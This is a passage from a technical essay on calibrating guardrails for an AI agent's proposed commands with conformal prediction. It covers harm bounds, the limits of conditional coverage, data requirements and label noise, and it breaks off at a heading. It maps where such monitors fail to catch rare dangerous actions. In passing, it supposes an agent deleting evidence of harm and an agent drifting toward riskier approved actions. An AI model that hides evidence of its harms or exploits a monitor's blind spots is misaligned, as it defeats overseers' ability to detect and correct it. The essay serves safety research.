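| 2.4% | 0.01 | 97.3% | 1.13 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 99.7% | 1.53 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 99.997% | 2.15 |

The increase in the limit looks modest only because normal errors rarely get very large. If unusual actions cause outages of several days, the higher quantiles fall among those outages, and the limit for every routine action becomes several days too. The last row also requires roughly 40,000 calibration cases, because with fewer, no past score is high enough. The method protects against every shift of the chosen size, including many that would never happen, so it requires more than a company would need if it could calibrate on unusual actions separately.

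Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image datasets that other researchers had rebuilt by following the original instructions. The new data still differed from the old. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage, and Cauchois and colleagues report that these sets were not substantially larger. In another experiment, they deliberately shifted the inputs of nine regression datasets and set ρ to 0.01. The robust method raised average coverage above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had fallen short.

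Someone still has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues look for groups of calibration cases with poor coverage and make ρ large enough to protect them, because future data could shift towards such groups. They call this approach heuristic, and it cannot reveal a danger that is absent from the calibration data. If errors of a certain size have probability zero under the calibration distribution, every distribution in the set also gives them probability zero, so no finite ρ protects against them.

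### Calibrating an upper probability of harm

ARIA wants an imprecise world model for handling Knightian uncertainty. A wrapper can use the upper probability of harm from such a model as a risk score. Suppose the credal set for the running example contains the one-rate model and the correct two-rate model. The upper probability of harm is then 0.6% for routine actions and 50% for unusual ones. With a target of 0.5%, conformal risk control would approve the routine actions and block the unusual ones, whereas it had to block everything with the one-rate model alone.

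Recorded outcomes can also show that a credal set is too narrow. Suppose the set gives each of many actions an upper probability of harm of at most 1%, but 6% of them end in harm. Then the set does not contain the true process. A harm rate below the upper probability shows much less, because the true rate may lie anywhere below that limit.

This makes it risky to calibrate an upper probability downwards. Suppose one hypothesis in the set implies that deleting a folder has a 20% chance of disabling the backups, and another implies that the folder is irrelevant. Nobody has deleted it, and the two hypotheses agree about every action in the records, so no score computed from those records can favour either. (Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding deals with a similar gap by assuming a limit on the influence of unrecorded causes.) If other actions with an upper probability of 20% have caused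 harm only 1% of the time, a wrapper that matched forecasts to outcomes would lower the figure for the folder to about 1%. The correction would be accurate for the actions in the records but would remove the only warning about the backups.

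## Average guarantees and guarantees for a single proposed action

In the running example, a guardrail that approves every action allows harm in about 0.6% of cases. This meets a 1% target, so a wrapper that checks only the average would accept the guardrail, even though half of the unusual actions end in harm.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) bounds how often the risk can be far above its average. By Markov's inequality, if the average risk is at most α, then at most a fraction α/r of cases can have a risk of r or more. With a 1% target, up to 2% of proposals could have a 50% risk of harm, which is twice the share in the running example. To guarantee that no more than one proposal in 10,000 has a 50% risk, the company would need a target of 0.005%, but the risk from routine actions alone is about twenty times that.

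A second bound uses the variance of the risk across cases. In the running example the variance is about 0.0025, which lowers the cap on the share of such proposals from 2% to 1.02%, close to the true share of 1%. But to estimate the variance, the company needs an estimate of the risk in each situation with a known maximum error. If that error could be as large as one percentage point, Colombo's formula would raise the cap to at least 8.6%, which is worse than the simple bound. The company can't tell from either bound which proposals are dangerous.

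### Why coverage cannot hold in every situation

Suppose the company asks for conditional coverage instead, with prediction sets that contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time for every individual action, whatever process generates the data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that such sets are nearly useless. The proof adapts an argument by Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and compares two worlds:

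1. Assume that, for some range of actions, the procedure leaves "harm" out of its set more than 5% of the time.
2. Pick a part of that range so narrow that the calibration data almost never include an action from it.
3. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only in this narrow part, where every action causes harm.
4. The calibration data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the procedure still leaves out harm more than 5% of the time. In the second world each omission is an error, which breaks the guarantee.

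The set must therefore contain "harm" at least 95% of the time for almost every action, even in a world where nothing causes harm. A guardrail that blocked an action whenever the set contained "harm" would block at least 95% of routine backups. For a numerical outcome, such as the length of an outage, the outcomes in the second world are spread over an enormous range, so the prediction set must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time. A procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible outcome 95% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would also satisfy the requirement.

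The theorem does not apply to situations that recur exactly. If the company described its actions only as "routine" or "unusual", it could calibrate each kind separately, but each guarantee would then be an average over actions of that kind. A full description of a command, including the file names and the state of the servers, almost never repeats, so this exception rarely helps with a single proposed command.

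An average guarantee can hold even when coverage is poor in rare situations, as Lei and Wasserman show in a simple example. X and Y are independent standard normal variables, and the smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc around the origin. When X is 0, Y falls inside the disc 97% of the time. When X is 2, coverage drops to 56%, and when X is above 2.15, the disc contains no value of Y.

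A weaker requirement would be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. The company could get this from an ordinary wrapper with a stricter overall level, because if at most 0.5% of all cases are errors, no group that large can have an error rate above 5%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can do essentially better than this on the average length of its prediction intervals. This is hard to improve on because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of. When no situation repeats, the cases that happened to turn out badly also form a group of situations, and the guarantee has to hold for them too.

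If the company does not name the groups, the best remedy it can expect is to lower the overall target, which in the running example would also block the routine actions.

### The probability of a single harmful event

A guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a set of possible outcomes does not provide one. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether an interval for such a probability can be valid without any assumption about how the risk depends on the action. A valid 95% interval only has to contain the true probability for 95% of actions on average.

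Two worlds with different risks can produce statistically identical records if no action occurs twice. In the first, every unusual action has a 50% risk of harm. In the second, half of the unusual actions are certain to cause harm and the others are harmless, with no pattern that separates them. No procedure can tell these worlds apart from their records. In the second world the true probability is always 0 or 1, and a valid interval has to contain it. A procedure whose intervals are valid there must therefore produce intervals that reach 0 or 1 just as often in the first world.

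Barber proves that if a procedure's intervals contain the probability of an event in at least 95% of cases under every distribution, they also contain the event's outcome, coded as 0 or 1, in at least 95% of cases. The theorem applies when no exact situation has a positive probability. If every action had a 50% risk, the interval would have to stretch from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of cases.

A second theorem gives the minimum average length. A harm bound U corresponds to the interval from 0 to U, so the length is the bound itself. If all actions have the same risk t, then

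average of U ≥ t / (2α), when t ≤ α < 1/2,

and average of U ≥ 1 − α / (2t), when α < t ≤ 1/2.

At α = 5%, a true risk of 1% requires an average bound of at least 10%, and a true risk of 50% requires at least 95%. More data cannot lower this minimum, because the formula does not depend on sample size. Barber also constructs a procedure whose average bound approaches this minimum as data accumulate, provided the underlying model estimates the risks more and more accurately.

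In the running example, the records are consistent with a tenth of the routine actions having a risk of just over 1% and the rest having none. A harm bound that holds for 99% of all actions even in that case can be 1% or lower for only about a tenth of the routine actions. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would then block about 90% of the routine actions, although their true risk is 0.1%. At the 95% level, the shortest valid intervals leave out the true risk of every unusual action, because those actions make up only 1% of cases and the intervals may miss 5%.

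This result matters more for harm bounds than the theorems of Vovk and of Barber and colleagues, which still allow average guarantees about outcomes. A harm bound for one action is a claim about a probability, and for such claims even the average guarantee is usually too loose to use.

One way to estimate the risk of a single action is to assume that similar actions have similar risks. Barber notes that if the risk changes only gradually with the action's features, a method that averages over the nearest past cases has an error proportional to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. If the risk follows a simple formula with a few unknown parameters, halving the error takes only four times as much data, but the result is wrong if the formula is wrong.

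### Guarantees for groups and shifts named in advance

The simplest substitute for conditional coverage is to name the groups that matter and calibrate each one separately. Vovk proves that the guarantee then holds within each group, by the same counting argument as before. In the running example, suppose the company applies risk control with a 1% target to routine and unusual actions separately. The guardrail then blocks all unusual actions and approves the routine ones. This works even with the one-rate model, and it prevents five-sixths of the expected harm while blocking 1% of proposals.

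Vovk's experiment with 4,601 emails shows the effect on real data. A wrapper set to a 5% error rate and calibrated on 999 messages made errors on 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits. When the two classes were calibrated separately, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

That experiment used the outcomes themselves as the groups, and a guardrail can do the same to limit how often it misses harm. At most 5% of the actions that would cause harm would then get a prediction set without "harm" in it. In the running example, routine actions cause about a sixth of all harms, so even with the correct two-rate model the guardrail would have to block every action to meet this limit. With a limit of 20%, it could approve the routine actions.

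Each group needs its own data. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall much below 100 calibration cases, and collecting 100 cases for a group that makes up 1% of proposals takes about 10,000 records. Someone also has to identify the group beforehand. Even then, the group's overall rate can hide dangerous actions, such as a few in an "unusual" group that always wipe the backups.

Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues describe a method that gives each case the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group it belongs to. These groups can be all neighbourhoods of similar cases, and the number of records needed then depends on how many features define similarity. Suppose the company describes each command by 4,000 numbers. With fewer than 2,000 records, the neighbourhood guarantee is no better than the strict overall level. For neighbourhoods that hold at least 1%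 of cases, the condition under which the method performs well requires over 100 million records, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, generalize from groups to shifts in the mix of cases. A shift is a function f that gives more weight to some situations and less to others. For a chosen class of such functions, their method aims for

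E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0, for every f in the class,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the prediction set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The condition means that coverage is still 1 − α after the reweighting. To achieve this, the method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the situation. It fits this threshold to the calibration scores by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, and it includes the new case in the fit.

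If the class consists of all weightings of routine and unusual actions, coverage holds whether unusual actions make up 1% of proposals or all of them. Unlike the method of Cauchois and colleagues, this method enlarges the prediction sets only to cover particular shifts, which the company must specify. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that specifying them requires precise knowledge of the expected changes, and that the resulting sets may be too large to be useful. The method also computes a new threshold for every case. When the class is very rich, the guarantee holds only up to an error term.

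Reweighting old records also assumes that each situation still leads to the same outcomes as before. If new hardware makes a routine command dangerous, no weighting of the old records will reveal the danger.

### Limiting the spread of the error rate

Instead of naming groups, one can require that the error rate not vary too much from place to place. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, average the error rate over a neighbourhood of similar cases and then limit the size of these local rates across randomly chosen neighbourhoods:

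(average of the local error rate to the power k)^(1/k) ≤ α.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary average guarantee. As k grows, it approaches a bound on the error rate in the worst neighbourhood. Lee and Ren focus on k = 2, which penalizes a few high error rates more than many low ones. With k = 2 and α = 10%, at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 20% or more, compared with half under the average guarantee.

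In the running example, the measure of similarity determines whether a guardrail that approves everything passes this test, so choosing the measure is as important as choosing the groups was. If the measure puts routine and unusual actions in separate neighbourhoods, the square root of the average squared risk is 5%, five times a 1% target, and the guardrail fails. If the measure mixes the two kinds, every neighbourhood has a risk of about 0.6% and the guardrail passes.

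The method needs neighbourhoods because a single outcome gives no information about a squared probability. A 50% risk in every situation produces the same records as an even mix of certain harm and certain safety, but the average squared risk is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. Two outcomes from the same situation would reveal the difference, because the chance that both are harmful is the square of the risk. Since situations rarely repeat, Lee and Ren assign two calibration cases to each random neighbourhood and count how often both are errors.

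The method can use only pairs in which both cases fall inside their neighbourhood. Because it treats the new case as a possible double error, it needs at least 10,000 such pairs at a 1% level, even if it finds no errors among them. When each neighbourhood holds 1% of cases, only one random pair in 10,000 qualifies, so the company would need 100 million pairs, or 200 million records. At a 10% level, with neighbourhoods that each hold 10% of cases, it would need at least 20,000 records.

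The method also sets one threshold for all cases, so it reduces the spread by being more cautious everywhere. It cannot account for differences between actions that the model's scores do not reflect. The one-rate model gives every action the same score, so the method would have to block every action.

### Guarantees for each decision

Decision-makers may care less about groups of situations than about the decisions they end up taking. In 2025 Kiyani and colleagues published a method for people who want to avoid bad outcomes rather than do well on average. A policy looks at the situation X and chooses an action a(X). The result has a utility, u, which depends on the action and on an unknown outcome Y. Along with the action, the policy issues a certificate, ν(X), a level that the utility should reach. The method makes the certificates as high as possible on average, subject to

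P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

They showed that the best policy of this kind can use a prediction set and a max-min rule. The policy finds each available action's worst utility over the outcomes in the set, then takes the action whose worst utility is highest. For a guardrail, suppose that approving a harmless action is worth 1, approving a harmful one is worth −200, and blocking is worth 0. If the set contains only "no harm", the rule approves the action with a certificate of 1. If it contains "harm", the rule blocks the action with a certificate of 0.

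The constraint is an average over all decisions, so reliable certificates for a safe and frequent action can make up for unreliable ones for surgery. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore impose the constraint for each action separately:

P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a ) ≥ 1 − α, for every action a.

The max-min rule stays the same, but the prediction sets have to change. Calibrating them is harder than it would be for fixed groups, because the policy creates the groups. Which patients are in the surgery group depends on the prediction sets, which depend on the thresholds being calibrated. Raising a threshold moves some patients to another treatment and so changes the error rates of both groups.

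Zhu and colleagues deal with this by giving each action its own threshold and fitting all the thresholds together. For each possible outcome, the algorithm adds the new case to the calibration data as if it had that outcome, refits the thresholds with an extension of the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, and keeps the outcome if it falls within the fitted set. The constraint then holds for every action if the cases are exchangeable.

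The result may be more cautious than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a specialized action is best for a few easy cases and bad for the rest. An ideal policy would use it for exactly those cases, but near the boundary the max-min rule may fall back on a safe default. For an action that the policy chooses with probability p, the theorem limits the excess coverage to the number of actions divided by (n + 1) × p, where n is the number of calibration cases. With two actions, 999 calibration cases and p = 1%, that limit is 20 percentage points, which is uninformative at a 95% level because coverage can't exceed 95% by more than 5 points anyway.

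Zhu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and an error limit of 5%. It was the only method whose error rate, averaged over 40 random seeds, stayed within the limit for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the test images, while the marginal method and the other methods they compared never did. It also made far fewer critical errors, meaning decisions with very bad consequences for the patient. However, its worst-case utility was slightly lower, and the average prediction set grew from 3.25 diagnoses to 3.37. Both methods usually ruled out at most one of the four diagnoses.

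In a second experiment, the system decided whether to recommend a film that a user would rate from 1 to 5. Recommending the film was worth the rating minus 3, and not recommending it was worth 0. The new method again kept the error rate within the limit for both decisions and made far fewer critical errors, with a worst-case utility close to that of the marginal method. In both experiments, the system's action did not affect the outcome, whereas a command's outcome depends on whether anyone runs it.

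For a guardrail, the new constraint improves on the old one by limiting harmful approvals as a share of approved actions instead of all proposals. But a guardrail that approves everything still passes in the running example, because only 0.599% of its approvals end in harm. The constraint averages routine and unusual approvals together because "approve" and "block" are the only listed actions.

The company could treat approving a routine action and approving an unusual one as separate decisions, which again requires naming the groups. It could not give every command its own guarantee, because the theory covers only finite lists of actions. For a continuous range of actions, Zhu and colleagues suggest either dividing the range into a finite number of steps or making the threshold a smooth function of the action. Their guarantee carries over to the first approach, but the second would need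 new proofs.

### Dividing the work between the model and the wrapper

A Bayesian can reply that the wrapper doesn't need to provide a guarantee about a single action. The world model estimates the risk of this command in this situation, and the wrapper only checks that the model's output is reliable on average. Lee and Ren similarly note that in ordinary conformal prediction, the quality of a prediction for an individual often depends more on the initial estimate than on the conformal step.

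This division of labour is sensible despite the impossibility theorems, which apply to methods that must work for every possible distribution. A Bayesian model restricts which distributions are possible. For example, its prior may make it likely that similar commands have similar risks. Vovk mentions that useful conditional coverage is possible if we assume a linear model with normally distributed errors. A Bayesian harm bound for a single action relies on the same kind of assumption.

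The average check does not test this assumption, because the one-rate model passes it as easily as the correct model does. Passing the check is good evidence about the overall harm rate but almost no evidence about the command under review.

Checks on named groups are more informative than the overall check, and a single check on unusual actions would be enough to reject the one-rate model. A model that passes many such checks deserves more trust than one that has passed only the overall check, because it could have failed any of them. However, Barber's two worlds give the same results on every such check unless a group separates the dangerous actions from the safe ones. Only repeated runs of the same command, for example on a faithful copy of the servers, could distinguish the two worlds.

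After calibrating by group, the company can say without trusting the model that approved routine actions cause harm at most 1% of the time, provided that new routine actions are exchangeable with the old ones. This guarantee would no longer hold if the agent began to favour the riskier actions within the group. The company must still rely on the model for any claim that deleting a particular folder is about as safe as the average routine action, or safer than deleting another folder. It also needs the model or a person to recognize which commands belong with the unusual actions.

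## How much calibration data a small harm bound needs

A limit of 1% is too loose for serious harm. Dalrymple's example safety requirement set the limit at one in 10,000. The amount of calibration data needed is inversely proportional to the limit.

### The lowest rate that n cases can support

A conformal limit on severity is infinite whenever the error rate α is below 1/(n + 1), because the threshold would then have to rank above all n past scores. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the resulting interval has the required coverage but no practical use. With the 99 outage records, the lowest error rate that gives a finite limit is 1%.

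Risk control has the same restriction because it counts the unseen new case as a harm. Under the rule that *CORA* uses, a target of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 cases in which the guardrail lets no harmful action through. If it lets one through, the requirement rises to 19,999. With too few cases, the company has to block everything.

This gives only an average guarantee. For 95% confidence that a fixed guardrail's harm rate is at most p, the company needs so many harmless cases that a higher rate would probably have shown itself:

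(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calls such zero-failure bounds classical and traces them to work from 1934 and 1983.

| Limit on the harm rate | Cases for the average guarantee, no harms | Cases for 95% confidence, no harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | 2,995,731 |

Collecting 29,956 cases takes about 300 days at 100 actions a day. A system whose true harm rate is below the limit may also fail the test. If the true rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of getting through 29,956 cases without harm is 22%. At one in 100,000, it is 74%.

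Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's beliefs about the harm rate. Finding no harm in 520 test prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a probability of 43%. Kaur judged eight existing test suites by this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

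The company also has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it restarted the count after every harm, it would eventually get a run of 29,956 cases without harm, whatever the harm rate. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that testers can check after every case and use to decide when to stop. The bound applies to the probability that the next case will contain a kind of failure not seen before, not to the total harm rate.

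### How coverage varies between calibration samples

Two companies with identical servers and models would get different thresholds, because their calibration data would differ. The resulting variation in coverage can be worked out by replacing each of the n past scores with the share of future cases that will score lower. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, these shares behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When the threshold is the kth smallest score, a company's actual coverage is the kth smallest share, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

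With 99 calibration cases and an intended error rate of 5%, coverage varies across calibration samples as Beta(95, 5), with mean 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of samples give coverage below 95%, and 2.5% give coverage below 90%, where the error rate is more than double the intended 5%.

The error rate varies much more, relative to its mean, when errors are rare. With 9,999 cases and a target error rate of one in 10,000, the threshold is the highest score, and the standard deviation of the error rate is about as large as its mean. The error rate exceeds the target in 37% of samples and is more than three times the target in 5%. If the company collects 29,956 cases and still uses the highest score, the chance of exceeding the target falls to 5%, by the same calculation as for zero harms.

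Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. With that many cases and a target error rate of 10%, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Achieving the same relative precision for an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about a million cases.

### Guarantees for the sample at hand

Learn-then-Test is a well-known way to get a high-probability guarantee, meaning one that holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets. It tests the hypothesis that a threshold is too risky and accepts the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that the method requires stronger assumptions about the calibration losses than exchangeability alone.

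When harm is rare, the choice of statistical test greatly affects how much data is needed. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from the output of vision-language models, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed risk, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 5% and no observed harms, a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 150 million cases with Hoeffding's inequality, but 29,956 with the exact formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality needs more because it allows for losses that vary as much as a coin toss, while the exact formula uses the fact that counts of rare events vary much less.

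Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, want a statement about the data the company has, instead of an average over datasets it might have had. If one sorts all possible losses from lowest to highest, the average loss is the area under the resulting curve. The n calibration losses are points on the curve, but their exact positions along it are unknown. For independent cases, the n + 1 gaps between positions follow a Dirichlet distribution that makes every division of the total length equally likely. Within a gap, the curve cannot rise above the next observed loss, and in the last gap it cannot rise above the maximum loss, B. The average loss is therefore at most

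L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where the Us are the gap lengths and the ℓs are the sorted losses.

Risk control keeps the mean of L⁺ below the target. Snell and Griffiths instead choose a threshold for which L⁺ is below the target with 95% probability. They compared the two rules in 10,000 simulated trials with ten calibration cases each. Risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials, compared with 0.11% for their method. In a second test, the task was to find all the objects in a photograph, with 1,000 photographs used for calibration.

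| Method | Trials over the target | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| High-probability guarantee with Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths, 95% level | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The method uses data more efficiently than Hoeffding's inequality when losses vary in degree, but for yes-or-no harm it needs no fewer cases than the classical bound. With no harms observed, L⁺ is the length of the last gap, which exceeds p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the company again needs 29,956 cases.

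Snell and Griffiths's bound fails for some priors, although they present it as valid for any prior consistent with the calibration data. After ten harmless deletions, the method gives at least an 80% probability that the harm rate is 15% or less. If a company initially gave a 90% probability to a harm rate of 20% and a 10% probability to a rate of 1%, Bayes' rule would put the probability of a rate of 15% or less at only 48%. The Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before anyone sees the losses, but the method keeps using it afterwards. It is safer to read the bound as a statement about how often the procedure succeeds. The bound also requires a known maximum loss and independent cases from an unchanging distribution.

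### Reaching rarer harm with a model

For harm that comes in degrees, Pasche and colleagues extend the conformal threshold beyond the largest past score. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to the calibration scores above a high threshold u. If 5% of scores exceed u, the estimated threshold for error rate α is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1],

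where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its heaviness. Since both are estimates, Pasche and colleagues recommend the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold.

The result depends strongly on ξ. With u = 10 minutes, σ = 5 minutes and α = one in 10,000, the margin added to the outage forecast is 41 minutes if ξ is close to 0, 85 minutes if it is 0.25 and 3.7 hours if it is 0.5. With 1,000 calibration cases, only 50 scores lie above u, and the standard error of the ξ estimate is about 0.18, which is too large to distinguish these values reliably.

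In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases, the cautious version nearly always reached the required coverage, for error rates down to one in 100,000. The plain estimate, without the confidence interval, often gave too little coverage. Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the Aare river in Bern, leaving out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed. With ten years of calibration data, the ordinary conformal limit at the 99.99% level was infinite, while theirs was finite and performed well over the 38 test years. But a method with exactly the right error rate would miss only 1.4 times on average in that period, so the test could not measure their method's error rate precisely.

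This approach again assumes that the largest errors follow the same pattern as the moderately large ones. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the finite-sample guarantee and that no method can keep it beyond the range of the data without further assumptions. On the servers, most long outages might come from slow restarts, but a month-long one might come from erased backups, and data on slow restarts give no information about those. Extrapolation also doesn't apply to a harm that either happens or does not, because such a harm has no tail of larger values.

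Near-misses are more common than harms, so bounding their rate takes fewer cases. Kaur points out that a judge who also flags borderline outputs raises the event rate and can make a category feasible to test. If at most one near-miss in 100 leads to harm, 299 cases without a near-miss are enough to show that near-misses occur at most 1% of the time and harm at most once in 10,000. This assumes that every harm begins as a recorded near-miss and that the one-in-100 ratio is right. Kaur compares near-misses to substitute outcomes in medicine, which are useful only if they predict the real outcome in the patients concerned. Checking the ratio takes 299 near-misses without harm, or about 30,000 actions if near-misses occur in 1% of them. The method therefore needs less new data than testing for harm directly only if the ratio carries over from earlier records or other systems.

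In simulation, the company can run dangerous commands as often as it likes. If only one kind of command could cause the harm, and it made up 1% of proposals, 299 harm-free simulated runs of that kind would support an overall limit of one in 10,000. Li and colleagues allow the mix of test cases to differ from real use by weighting each case by the ratio of its real frequency to its test frequency. The tester has to know this ratio, and it must have an upper limit, so the tests must include every kind of real task. The weights correct only the mix of tasks, so the bound still assumes that the simulator, itself a world model, reproduces the real faults.

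Another shortcut is to test safeguards separately. If harm requires both the guardrail and the backup to fail, and each fails at most 1% of the time, then both fail at most one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since a command unusual enough to get past the guardrail might also be one that the backup cannot undo. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that without any assumption about how failures depend on each other, testing the components gains nothing over testing the whole system.

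### Wrong, missing and late harm labels

All these numbers rest on the assumption that the records of harm are correct. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found that random labelling errors usually make conformal sets too cautious, because the errors make the model look worse than it is when the threshold is set. They calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, about 5% of which were wrong, and tested it against the majority vote of about 50 people. Coverage was about 93% instead of the intended 90%. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, extended the analysis to risk control.

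The same caution can make a guardrail useless. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust a language model's choice between two answers, kept its error rate below 10% even after researchers randomly flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels. At 20%, however, it declined to judge almost every case in many settings. For a limit of one in 10,000, far less noise is enough. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that is wrong equally often in both directions:

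observed rate = (1 − 2η) × true rate + η,

where η is the judge's error rate. With η = 1%, a true harm rate of one in 10,000 appears as 1.01%, and a system that never causes harm appears as 1%. Subtracting the judge's errors requires a very precise estimate of η. To get its standard error down to half the limit, the company would need about four million checked labels.

Errors that hide harm are more dangerous. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' simulations, mislabelling the rarest class as the most common one pushed coverage below the target. They compare this to medical data in which annotators mistake rare abnormal cases for normal ones. Incident logs are likely to err in the same direction. If a log misses nine out of ten harms, routine actions that cause harm one time in 1,000 appear to meet a limit of one in 10,000. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any labelling noise,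 some conformity score gives lower coverage than clean labels would, so no general guarantee is possible.

Correcting for label errors requires knowing how they arise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would give if the noise level is known and the errors depend only on the true label. *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) handles missing or corrupted outcomes if side information explains which ones are affected. A record of which servers had logging switched off might provide that information. It would not be enough if, on the same server, harmful actions were more likely than harmless ones to go unrecorded, for example because an agent deletes the evidence.

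Audits require fewer assumptions. Li and colleagues combine an automatic judge with correct labels for a randomly audited sample of cases. The method stays valid however inaccurate the judge is, provided that every true failure has some chance of being audited. On records of coding agents, getting the bound on new kinds of failure below 10% took 3,045 sessions, all correctly labelled. Random audits reduced the number of correct labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A second method, which obtained a correct label whenever the judge's confidence was low, needed 3,297 labels, more than the 3,045 needed when every session was labelled.

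Late labels cause a related error if the company counts an action as harmless because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose nobody notices lost records for 90 days. At 100 actions a day, the latest 9,000 cases cannot count towards the 29,956, and the guardrail may approve thousands of similar actions before anyone discovers the first loss. Online versions of conformal prediction, which adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, also react late. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that they can overshoot because they issue several predictions before seeing the effect of an adjustment. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), the error terms in the guarantee grow in proportion to the longest permitted delay, and the method discards any outcome that arrives later, so a 30-day limit would exclude a loss discovered after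 90 days.

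## Experiments with deliberately wrong Bayesian models

Checking a limit of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of accurate records, but researchers can test the coverage theorem on a few hundred cases with common outcomes. When they give a Bayesian model a known flaw, the theorem still guarantees the conformal wrapper's coverage for exchangeable cases. The experiments therefore measure how badly the model does without the wrapper and how much wider its intervals have to become with it.

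### Two bad priors for the same patients

Fong and Holmes first tested conformal Bayes, their method of reweighting posterior samples, on the records of 442 diabetes patients. They used ten measurements, such as blood serum levels, to predict how far each patient's disease had progressed. They rescaled progression to a standard deviation of 1 and used a linear model with normally distributed errors. In each of 50 random splits, they fitted the model to 70% of the patients and computed 80% intervals for the rest.

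The flaw was in the prior for the size of the errors. A reasonable prior allowed a standard deviation of around 1, while the bad one put nearly all its weight below 0.05.

| Prior for the errors | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Wrapped coverage | Wrapped width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Bad | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

With the bad prior, the wrapper widened the intervals from 1.14 to 1.87, the same width as with the reasonable prior. The bad prior didn't make the wrapped intervals worse because conformal Bayes uses only the order of the scores. If the model assumes the same error size for every patient, making that size too small changes all the predictive densities but hardly changes the order of patients from best to worst fit.

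Conformal wrapping took about 0.7 seconds per split, after more than 20 seconds of posterior sampling. The bad prior made the reweighting less reliable for outcomes far from the prediction, although enough samples remained at the 80% level. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (2026) proposes a correction for shortcuts of this kind. The correction compares the new case with each past case in turn, using posterior samples drawn without that past case.

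A second bad prior forced the effects of all ten measurements to almost zero. Bayesian coverage fell only to 77.9%, and the wrapper raised it to 80.9%, but the wrapped intervals were 2.60 wide instead of 1.86. If progression is roughly normally distributed, an 80% interval that ignored the measurements would be about 2.56 wide for every patient. The model could no longer distinguish between patients. It stayed close to calibrated because the error term absorbed the unexplained differences, and its estimated standard deviation rose from 0.71 to 1.

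### Models that are already cautious

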